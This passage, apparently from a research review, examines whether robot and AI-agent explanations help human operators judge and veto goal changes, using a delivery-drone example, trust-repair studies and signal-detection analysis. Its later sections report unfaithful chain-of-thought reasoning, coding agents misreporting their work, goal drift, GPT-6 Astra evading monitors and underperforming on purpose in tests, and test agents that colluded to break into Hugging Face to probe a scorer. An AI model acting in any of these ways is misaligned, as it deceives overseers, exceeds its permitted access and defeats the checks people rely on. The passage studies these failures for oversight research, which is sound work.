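Admitting an error restored the benevolence and integrity ratings almost completely and the ability rating in part. Explaining a choice restored only some of the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further than it had after the explosion. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, but that can't account for the difference between the two versions.

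It made no difference whether the partner was a soldier or a robot. Kox and colleagues had expected people to forgive a human's error more readily than a robot's, and a robot's risky choice more readily than a human's. They suggest the two may have seemed too alike, because both were on-screen characters that couldn't hold a conversation.

Participants had good reason to rate their partner's benevolence lower after the choice explanation, since they had learned that it would accept a risk to them to save time and would presumably do so again. The recovery of the ability rating after the error is harder to justify, because a sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next. A designer who relied on these ratings would prefer an admission of error to an admission of choice, even though a supervisor could better predict what the machine will do next from the admission of choice.

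Kox and colleagues point out that soldiers might have minded the choice less than students did, because soldiers may have learned to put the mission first. They also suspect that the late disclosure lowered the integrity rating, since the scouts learned only halfway through that their safety was not the partner's top priority. If the drone's operator learned before take-off that the drone ranks lives above parcels, the operator might react less strongly to the airlift.

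### Blaming outside causes

Some participants in the scout experiment did not hold the partner responsible for its weak sensor. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect," as though the sensors were separate equipment. This separation may be why an admission of error repaired trust so well. *Attribution theory*, the psychological account of how people assign causes to events, distinguishes causes within the actor from causes in the circumstances.

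Bai and Chen (2024), in *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations*, applied this theory to a navigation task in which a robot took a different route from the one a person had directed. The robot blamed its own integrity or ability, blamed something external, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues, blaming external factors repaired trust best, and of the three explanations, blaming integrity repaired it least.

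When the cause of a departure really is external, the operator has no reason to trust the drone less. A drone that flies around a fire, for example, has done nothing wrong. The robots in the two route experiments gave external reasons, a dry river and something noticed in the surroundings. But a departure often has several true causes, and the one that reduces trust least may also be the least helpful to the operator. Suppose the operator asks the drone why it came home from the hospital with the parcel still on board.

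| The drone's answer | Where it puts the cause | What the operator could correct |
|---|---|---|
| "The driver's weight used up my fuel." | Outside the drone | Nothing |
| "I underestimated the fuel I'd need to carry a person." | The drone's ability | The drone's fuel model |
| "I ranked the driver above your parcel." | The drone's priorities | The ranking, if they disagree with it |

All three answers could be true of the same flight. If Bai and Chen's result carries over, the first answer would preserve the most trust, but the operator would then send the drone out again with the same faulty fuel model and the same ranking. If the external cause is false, the damage is greater, because the operator may also take precautions against something that never happened.

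A robot could deceive its operators without anyone intending it to. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, published in June 2025, treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates how likely each message is to change it after a failed delivery. With a long explanation, high trust stays high with a probability of 0.74, and low trust becomes high with a probability of 0.1, the highest chance of repair for any message. A denial is better at keeping trust high because people then blame the failure on something else. A robot that used such estimates to choose its messages could therefore end up denying its failures to the operators who trusted it most, who may be the least likely to check.

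In an online experiment with 743 observations, Zhang (2021) compared apologies that blamed the robot itself, apologies that blamed outside causes, denials, and no repair. Attribution theory accounted for only part of the differences in how people responded.

### Apologies, denials and admissions

Research on trust repair began by studying mistakes, and the usual strategies are apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Esterwood and Robert reviewed the studies in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* and wrote that it was still largely unknown whether these strategies worked for robots. Webb and colleagues cite a later experiment by the same two researchers in which a robot broke people's trust several times, and none of the four strategies fully restored it.

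Apologies don't suit departures well because, as Lyons and colleagues point out, a robot that does something unexpected may not have made a mistake. If the drone apologised for the airlift, the operator could reasonably conclude that it would deliver the parcel next time. If the drone would do the same again, the apology would give the operator a less accurate idea of its priorities than saying nothing would.

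A trust score can miss the discomfort that a robot's denial causes. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to explanation and silence, after both moral violations and performance failures.

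Some evidence favours admitting faults. *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) varied whether a robot showed awareness of its own failures in a physical task with 54 people. People consistently gave higher ratings to robots that showed this awareness, especially after failures in grasping and planning. This fits the scout experiment, where admitting an error repaired more trust than admitting a choice. Both results concern failures, however, and neither shows how people would react to a robot that admitted it had meant to depart from its orders.

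### What people do after an explanation

Trust matters to a supervisor mainly because it affects what people do, and a few experiments measured behaviour directly. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people one way while the crowd moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. So an explanation can increase compliance without giving people a better reason to comply. The experiment built on earlier findings that people tend to trust robots too much in emergencies, and uninformative explanations could make that worse.

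Explanations can also affect how closely people watch a robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) had participants do their own task while a robot worked autonomously, and measured *neglect tolerance*, people's willingness to leave the robot alone and get on with their own work. People who had heard beforehand how the robot would behave were more likely to neglect it in the first trials. Rosenthal and Carter see this as a benefit because it counteracts the effect of a new robot's novelty. Looking up less often saves a supervisor's attention as long as the robot behaves as described, but the supervisor will also take longer to notice that it has left its route.

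## Whether explanations help operators tell good departures from bad ones

An operator who trusts a drone more after an explanation will probably stop it less often, whether or not the drone is right. Supervisors need explanations that improve their *discrimination*, the ability to tell warranted departures from unwarranted ones. Several experiments have measured something close to this by giving people a mix of good and bad advice from a machine and recording which advice they rejected.

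### Separating judgement from willingness to stop

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well people judge from how ready they are to act. Let H be the share of unwarranted departures that an operator stops, and F the share of warranted departures that the operator stops by mistake. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. An operator who stops good and bad departures equally often has a d′ of 0, whether that means stopping 10% of them or 90%. A second number, the *criterion*, measures how reluctant the operator is to stop the machine at all:

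c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose an operator sees a drone leave its route and gets no explanation. The operator is suspicious and stops most departures, good or bad. The designers then add a reassuring message, such as "I am responding to a higher-priority event", and the operator relaxes. In another version, the drone sends a photograph of what it found.

| What the operator receives | Unwarranted departures stopped | Warranted departures stopped | d′ | Correct decisions per 100 departures, if 10 are unwarranted |
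|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 44 |
| Reassuring message | 50% | 28% | 0.58 | 70 |
| Photograph | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80 |

The reassuring message raised c from −0.55 to 0.29 and left d′ almost unchanged. The operator became more accepting but no better at telling warranted departures from unwarranted ones, and let through five of the ten unwarranted departures instead of two. Counting correct decisions would hide this. The count rose from 44 to 70 only because most departures were warranted and the operator interfered with fewer of them. An operator who never stopped the drone would make 90 correct decisions, more than the operator with the photograph.

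### A robot scout with a faulty camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill analysed data from 140 people who searched simulated towns with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

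About half of the participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one whose camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the robot's assessment, while others also heard how confident the robot was, for example 78%, or what each of its sensors had detected. Software produced these explanations from the model the robot used to make decisions.

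| Faulty robot's message | Correct decisions | Wrong assessments rejected | Right assessments rejected | d′ | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 71.9% | 43% | 22% | 0.6 | 4.31 |
| With confidence figure | 91.9% | 72% | 4% | 2.3 | 6.15 |
| With sensor findings | 87.0% | 67% | 9% | 1.8 | 6.07 |

Wang and colleagues report averages for correct decisions, trust ratings and how often people followed the robot. The rejection rates and d′ follow from those averages if one in six of the robot's assessments was wrong for each participant. That is only roughly true, because people who restarted a town encountered some buildings twice.

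Even so, the gain is too large to come only from a change in how willing people were to follow the robot. Following the faulty robot every time would have been right in about 83% of cases. People who heard only its assessment did worse than that, and people who heard either kind of explanation did better. The explanations had no significant effect on how much of the robot's advice people followed, so they mainly changed which advice people followed.

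The confidence figure was useful because the robot's working sensors could contradict a faulty one. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile talk, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong assessment. If all the sensors had made the same mistake, the figure would have stayed high and been useless. With the faultless robot, neither explanation made a significant difference to any measure.

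Trust scores alone would have been misleading. People who received explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the faultless one, although the faulty robot's camera was no better than before. The explanations did not make people trust a worse machine correspondingly less, but they did help people make better decisions.

### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

An experiment on route changes found the opposite result for trust. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for enemies. The RoboLeader agent recommended leaving the planned route 18 times, and 6 of those recommendations were wrong. A commander sent messages reporting whether there really was activity on the route, so attentive participants could spot the wrong recommendations.

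Wright and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 60 new people each time. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The last group received the reason and the age of the report, for example one, four or six hours. In the second version, the map also showed events on the alternative route, and the longer reasons covered both routes. The d′ values are approximate because they use each group's averages.

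| Map shows events on | Agent's message | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | Trust (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | Recommendation | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| Planned route | With reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| Planned route | With reason and its age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 61.6 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 83% | 31% | 1.5 | 51.0 |
| Both routes | With reason | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | 51.8 |
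| Both routes | With reason and its age | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 52.0 |

In the first version, a short reason greatly reduced complacency, which Wright and colleagues measured as accepting wrong advice. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had received no reasons. The reason probably helped because it named an event that participants could look for in the commander's messages.

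Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think it created ambiguity, since participants had to decide for themselves whether a six-hour-old report of fog still counted. The group that saw the report's age trusted the agent most but accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the group that judged best, which trusted the agent least. Trust scores would therefore have led a designer to choose the worse of these two messages.

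Some participants still accepted wrong advice when it came with a reason. In the first version, they took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds for participants who accepted wrong advice that came without one. Wright and colleagues suggest that the faster group may have deliberated less.

In the second version, giving reasons made no reliable difference. The map already showed the events the reasons mentioned, so the message added little. Winikoff's study was similar, because participants had read a description of the situation before the explanation.

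Of the two groups that received only a recommendation, the one with the fuller map rejected both wrong advice (83% versus 46%) and right advice (31% versus 7%) much more often. The groups' d′ was almost the same. The extra information seems to have made people readier to overrule the agent without making them better at telling wrong advice from right. Measuring only complacency would have missed the increase in rejections of right advice.

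### Advice on several unmanned vehicles

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies of agents that show people their reasoning. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, an agent recommended one of two plans for a team of unmanned vehicles, and participants either accepted it or took the other plan. The plans differed in speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The figures come from Bhaskara's account of the results, and d′ is calculated from them.

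| What the agent showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

When the agent gave its reasons, participants got better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Showing the agent's uncertainty as well mainly helped them reject bad advice, which matters most to a supervisor. The extra information did not slow their decisions, and their trust rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty.

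This seems to contradict the convoy experiment, where information about the quality of the evidence did harm. The wording may explain the difference. Mercado and colleagues' agent named the weak point in its plan, such as uncertainty about how fog would affect speed, so participants could consider whether speed mattered for the mission. The convoy agent gave the age of its evidence in hours and left participants to work out what followed from it.

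Other results in Bhaskara's review also suggest that adding information does not always help. In an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, people accepted correct advice most often when the agent showed both predictions and uncertainty, though the paper gave no statistics for this. But showing uncertainty lowered usability ratings. In a 2015 route-planning task by Wright and colleagues, people who received both reasons and predictions about resources used more fuel than people who received only reasons.

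### Whether a good explanation hides a mistake

A fluent explanation might keep a supervisor from noticing an error. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) summarises a relevant experiment. Julia Wright and her colleagues showed people simulated soldiers and a robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, on a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread the situation and did the wrong thing. It always explained its actions, its reasons and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

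Despite the deeper explanations, people kept rating the robot as less reliable after one error, even when it made no more. The ratings slowly recovered, but people stayed less sure of their own assessments. More transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

So participants noticed the mistakes despite the explanations. But they had help that a drone's operator would lack, because soldiers beside the robot were doing the right thing at the same moment. Participants also gave ratings instead of making decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped the robot in time, or whether they would have stopped it when it was right.

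### Confidence without understanding

An operator can make better decisions about a machine and still understand it less well. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues repeated the building search with 61 students at a US military school. Each student did eight missions with different versions of the robot, which was wrong about 3 of the 15 buildings in every town.

Without a confidence figure, students followed the robot 89.3% of the time and decided correctly 69% of the time. Always following it would have made them correct 80% of the time, 11 points more. Since they overruled it in only about 11% of cases, they were wrong nearly every time they did. With a confidence figure, they overruled it twice as often and decided correctly 85.1% of the time.

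After each mission, the students also had to name the robot's faulty components. Their average score, out of 1, was 0.41 without the confidence figure and 0.28 with it, although they felt they understood the robot better with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who had the figure relied on it, while the others had to think about where the errors came from. Relying on the figure can be acceptable for a supervisor during a mission but a problem afterwards. An operator who knows only that the drone reported 60% confidence about a crash can decide to stop the drone, but can't tell the engineers that its camera mistakes training dummies for casualties.

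*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), a conference paper from Heriot-Watt University, reports a similar problem with explanations in words. Online participants watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection and answered questions about what had happened, how confident they were in their understanding and how much they trusted the robot. Explanations that included the robot's history raised trust and confidence, and helped people keep an accurate picture of what had happened, but only if they also gave the context. Some versions that lacked context left people confident without good reason.

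The drone's report after its airlift could mislead an operator in the same way. "I flew to the hospital, found that I couldn't deliver the parcel and came home" is accurate, but they could read it and confidently assume a mechanical fault. Adding that carrying an injured driver had used up the fuel would prevent that mistake.

### Watching less closely

In an experiment by Rosenthal and Carter, people who received a short explanation watched a new robot less closely. The 60 participants played a video game while a small robot crossed three large maps, and they pressed a button if it entered certain squares. Half of them also heard one extra sentence saying that designers had programmed the robot to avoid those squares.

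Although the people who heard the extra sentence paid less attention, they reported the robot's errors as quickly as the others did, and almost everyone reported them accurately. "Neglect" is therefore too strong a word, and they may have divided their attention better. However, the task made errors easy to catch, because each run lasted about a minute and contained at most one error, the designers had named the forbidden squares in advance, and a glance was enough to check.

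When the robot entered a forbidden square, people who had heard the extra sentence were more likely to say that it was malfunctioning than people whose robot had made no error. Those who had heard the sentence knew what the robot was supposed to do. An explanation before a mission can give operators a standard for recognising departures, even if it also makes them look up less often.

Reading explanations also takes attention from other tasks. In the second convoy experiment, people who received reasons along with how old those reasons were spotted about 40 enemy targets, compared with 48 for people who received only reasons. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the first experiment found no similar difference.

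### What the operator can check

These results fit a fairly simple account of when an explanation improves judgement. It has to differ between warranted and unwarranted departures, and the operator has to be able to use the difference in the time available. In symbols, let E be what the operator receives and

L = P(E | unwarranted) / P(E | warranted).

After an operator sees an explanation, the odds that the departure is unwarranted are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of getting that explanation if the departure is unwarranted, divided by the probability of getting it if the departure is warranted. If the ratio is 1, the explanation should not change the operator's mind.

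Suppose that one in ten of the drone's goal changes is unwarranted. The drone stops over a road and reports, "I'm helping an injured driver." It would send the same message if it had mistaken a training exercise for a crash. The message is therefore equally likely whether or not the change is warranted (L = 1), and the chance that the change is unwarranted stays at one in ten. An operator who is reassured by the message becomes more willing to accept the change, but no better at judging whether it is warranted.

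Suppose the drone also sends a photograph, and something looks wrong in 80% of the photographs from unwarranted changes and in 10% of those from warranted ones. If something looks wrong, L = 8, and the chance that the change is unwarranted rises to 47%. If nothing does, L = 0.22, and the chance falls to about 2%. These figures are also illustrative, but explanations in the experiments could likewise help reveal a mistake. The confidence figure was lower when the robot scout was wrong, and the reason for rerouting a convoy could conflict with the commander's message.

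An operator should stop the drone when the odds that the change is unwarranted exceed the harm of a wrong stop divided by the harm of wrongly letting it continue. While the drone is hovering, a wrong stop wastes perhaps a minute, so a 47% chance that the change is unwarranted is easily enough to justify stopping. Once the driver is in the air, a wrong stop could be fatal, and the same photograph no longer justifies stopping.

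Messages can influence people even when they contain nothing to check. In Nayyar and colleagues' simulated emergency, even an uninformative explanation made people more likely to follow the robot. In some versions of the military school experiment, the robot acknowledged each mistake and promised to update its algorithms. When the robot gave no confidence figure, the acknowledgment and promise raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13 out of 7 (p = 0.054), but had no significant effect on decisions. Students met each version of the robot for only one mission, so they never saw whether it kept the promise.

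A statement of priorities, such as "A life comes before a parcel", would also be the same whether or not the crash was real. The operator can use it to object to the ranking, but not to check the facts.

A reason that can be checked helps only people who check it. In the second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how prone each person was to complacency. When the agent gave no reasons, people with high and low scores rejected wrong advice about equally often. When it gave reasons, the less complacent people did better than the more complacent ones, and the gap widened when the agent also showed how old its information was.

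### From advice to a goal change already under way

Operators would probably judge goal changes less well than the advice experiments suggest. In the convoy experiment, the simulation paused at every recommendation until the participant accepted or rejected it. If the participant had not acknowledged the recommendation within 15 seconds, the convoy would have kept to its original route, so inattention was safe. When a drone changes its own goal, the change goes ahead if the operator misses it, and the operator has to notice it among other work before judging it.

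People in these experiments also had good reason to look for errors. A third of the convoy recommendations were wrong, as were a fifth or a sixth of the assessments in the building searches. If only one in a hundred of a drone's goal changes were unwarranted, its operator would have much less reason to keep checking. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which consistently reliable systems encouraged people to trust them too much.

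Feedback also matters. Someone who entered a building learned at once whether the robot had been right, and could develop a rule such as ignoring it when its confidence fell below 75%. An operator who stops an airlift may never find out whether the driver needed it, and an operator whose machine seldom changes its goal gets little practice at judging the changes.

The advice experiments also didn't test disagreements over priorities, such as when an operator disputes how a drone ranks its goals. The agent and the participant had the same goal, either getting the convoy through or searching the town, and disagreed only about the facts.

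The experiments provide less evidence about time limits than their settings suggest. The military school students had ten minutes to search 15 buildings, but no individual decision had a deadline. In the first convoy experiment, participants chose about eight seconds after the agent's alert, and reasons made no significant difference to that time. In the second, participants given the longer reasons averaged 12.5 seconds, compared with 10.9 for those given none, but this difference wasn't significant either. These times suggest that a trained person can read and act on a short reason well within the drone's 90 seconds if the information needed to check it is already on the screen. They don't show whether people stay accurate under a deadline, or when the evidence has to arrive over a slow link.

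### A test with a deadline and a veto

None of the experiments described here combined a goal change, a deadline and a veto. A test that did could use the delivery drone and a mission brief that states the operator's priorities, so that participants have a standard to apply. Each participant would supervise a series of flights containing 24 goal changes, half of them unwarranted, mixed with ordinary deliveries and detours. The unwarranted ones should have different causes:

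- *Wrong diagnosis*: the drone mistakes a training exercise for a crash.
- *Missing fact*: the operator knows that an ambulance is already arriving.
- *Wrong priority*: the drone abandons a parcel that the brief ranks first.

Each unwarranted departure needs a warranted counterpart that looks similar, such as one prompted by a real crash with no ambulance nearby. Experienced operators would classify every case beforehand, using the facts available at the time and without knowing the outcome. Participants would not learn the outcome until the end. Both precautions are needed because people in Kox and colleagues' river experiment rated an identical decision very differently depending on how it turned out.

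The drone would announce each change 90 seconds before acting and carry on unless the participant vetoed it. Participants would also have a second task that took real attention. The experimenters would assign them to one of four groups, which would receive:

1. the announcement alone
2. the announcement and a reassuring sentence with no information in it
3. the announcement and the drone's reason
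4. the announcement, the reason and a photograph or sensor reading

Comparing the reason with the empty reassurance would show whether the reason's content matters or whether any message makes people more accepting. The main results would be H, F, d′ and c for each group, and how much time was left when people intervened. The experimenters could give a trust questionnaire afterwards, but would report it separately.

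Someone who stops all 12 unwarranted changes has a hit rate (H) of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number stopped and one to the total, which gives 12.5/13, or 96%. One person's d′ would also be very noisy. If a participant's true rates were 80% and 20%, the standard error with 12 cases of each kind would be about 0.6, so only group averages would be informative. Averaging over 40 people in each group would reduce this error to about 0.1, though differences between people would add to it.

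Two variations would make the result more useful to designers. The first would make only 2 of the 24 changes unwarranted, to test whether people keep checking a machine that is usually right. The second would shorten the deadline to 60 and then 30 seconds, to find out when a photograph that takes 15 seconds to inspect stops helping. Designers could use that result to set the drone's hovering time.

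## Whether the stated reason is the real reason

An operator can compare the drone's message with a photograph to find out whether the message is true, but the photograph can't show whether the stated reason made the drone change its goal. An explanation is *faithful* if it states the factors that produced the behaviour, so a message can be true without being faithful.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

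Suppose the drone turns back and reports, "I'm bringing the parcel home because there is smoke over the drop-off." An operator could receive this message in three different situations.

| Failure | What happened | What the operator sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | A low battery reading made the drone turn back before it saw any smoke, and the program that writes its messages picked the smoke as the reason | A photograph of real smoke | The times in the drone's log |
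| False belief | The drone turned back because its camera software classified fog as smoke | A photograph of fog | The photograph |
| Omission | Smoke made the drone turn back, but it had rejected a clear approach from the other side that would have taken six minutes longer | A photograph of real smoke | The list of options it rejected |

Only the misreport is plainly unfaithful, and it is also the hardest to catch because everything the operator can check is true. The operator will probably wait for the smoke to clear and send the drone out again with the same weak battery. The explanation based on a false belief is a faithful account of a bad decision, and the operator can see the mistake immediately in the photograph. The explanation with the omission gives a real cause, but an operator who would have accepted a six-minute delay never learns that it was an option.

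An explanation can mislead by leaving out a cause. If the drone turns back from smoke only when its battery is below half, the smoke is a real cause, but an operator told only about the smoke will wrongly expect the drone to turn back from it on a full charge.

### Agents that read their reasons from a record

A goal-driven agent can avoid misreporting its reasons because the program that explains a decision reads the same stored entries as the program that made it. If the entry "smoke at drop-off" triggered the drone's rule, the explanation can cite that entry.

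Agents that reason by explicit rules also allow a stronger guarantee. Luckcuck and colleagues point to AJPF, a tool that exhaustively checks a BDI agent's program before deployment and can prove that the agent's decisions always satisfy a given property. One of their examples is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, which could be true even if the agent is in the wrong place.

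So the guarantee covers the step from the agent's beliefs to its choice. It doesn't extend to:

- *Sensor errors*. If a faulty gauge reads 20% on a full battery, the trace faithfully records 20%.
- *Wrong diagnoses*. The trace may hold "building on fire" when the smoke comes from a barbecue.
- *Simplified wording*. A program that reduces ten factors to one sentence chooses which nine to leave out. If a language model writes the sentence, it can also add something that was never in the trace.
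- *Learned components*. If a neural network scores the goals, the trace can store the scores but not what produced them. Luckcuck and colleagues also warn that a part of the system which operates separately from the decision-maker will be difficult to explain.

### Agents that write their own reasons

An agent built on a large language model generates text, some of which other software carries out as commands. Its goal is usually a sentence in its instructions, and there may be no separate record of the goal it is pursuing now. People increasingly hand such agents whole tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025.

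These agents state reasons in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as they work, and in their report to the user. They generate both in the same way as any other text, so nothing in the design ensures that the stated reason is the real one.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought gives its real reasons by planting a cue that should not affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments that attributed an answer to an authority figure or arranged the example questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects later figures. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models that write out long reasoning disclosed using a planted hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young found in 2026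 that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 openly available models, and that a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues devised:

- Ask for the answer with no reasoning, and see whether it is the same.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.
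- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same after testers insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning or replace that reasoning with filler, the model probably wasn't using it. These percentages don't apply directly to goal changes, because the tests mostly concern single answers to set questions.

The closing reports have a different weakness. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of their actions, across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 actions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the log from the report alone. Summaries are meant to leave out most actions. The more worrying result is that the further an agent's work diverged from its stated plan, the more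 its report resembled the plan instead of the work, so an operator who relied on the report would learn least about the departures that most needed explaining.

A report can also overstate its evidence by drawing a false conclusion from a real test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent trying to fix a plugin that hung on startup. The agent ran a test with a stand-in for the real software, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung again on the user's next attempt.

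### Goal drift

A language-model agent can also move away from its goal without deciding to. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from its instructed goal, and *Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to measure it. All the agents in that study drifted more when the task was long and something in the environment pushed them towards a competing goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a fictional investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The two aims were mutually exclusive. Drift at step t was

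GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money.

An agent with 8 of its 10 million dollars in the right stocks therefore scores 0.2, and one that has switched entirely scores 1.

Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the direction of the record they inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A supervisor who replaces a drifting agent mid-mission and has the replacement continue from the same log could therefore pass the drift on.

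Some agents named the right goal but still failed to pursue it. In one version of Menon and colleagues' experiment, the agents had to cut emissions first and then return to maximising profit. Most recognised when to switch and put new money into profitable stocks, but left the old money where it was. Such an agent would state the correct goal if asked. In another version, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions partway through, and two models kept pursuing the old one. The researchers could not tell whether those models had missed the change or chosen to ignore it.

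Unclear instructions caused part of the apparent drift. When the researchers spelled out that the goal applied to money already invested, one model that had struggled with the goal followed it consistently. These are simulations with ten runs each. Preliminary results from a second setting, a hospital emergency queue, suggest that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

Drift is hard to explain because there may be no moment when the goal changes. The drone that left its delivery to go to a crash had an entry in its trace for the new goal. But an agent that drifts makes a series of small choices, and a supervisor who asks about any one of them will get a reasonable answer.

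### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues looked for departures in everyday use by collecting 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Software that they checked against human judgements identified 6,623 accounts of an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected.

| What the user reported | Share of the 6,623 accounts |
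|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from an agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

Departures from instructions and departures from plans together make up almost a quarter of the accounts. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that didn't ask as about agents that asked too much. The last row covers the situation that goal reasoning is meant to handle. It has only 35 complaints, perhaps because most of the posts are about coding, where circumstances seldom change without the user knowing.

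These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they had met most often were not the ones that dominated Reddit (ρ = 0.03). Respondents expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61), and misreported actions were among the failures they rated both severe and hard to notice. One user no longer relies on the agent's summary and always checks the record of changed files before accepting work.

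### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

A chain of thought is useful for oversight only if it reveals what a supervisor needs to know. *Monitorability* is the extent to which it does so. It differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* explains, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on the test of that control, up from 16.1%. The model's technical documentation, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decline "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

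OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers pushed it to avoid notice. In the adversarial tests, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that the evidence that Astra can escape its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to try, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

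A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't automatically make up for a loss of visibility. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model departs improperly in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and monitors catch nine of them, while a newer model does so in five and monitors catch three. The newer model behaves better, but two improper departures go unnoticed instead of one. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

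### Reconstructing motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files.

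The transcripts suggested that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, though an observer who saw only the break-in might have assumed they were stealing the answers to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. The investigators used software to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified around 60 as seeking information about the scorer and roughly 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

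The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and their reasoning accurately recorded this belief. They spent much of their effort trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

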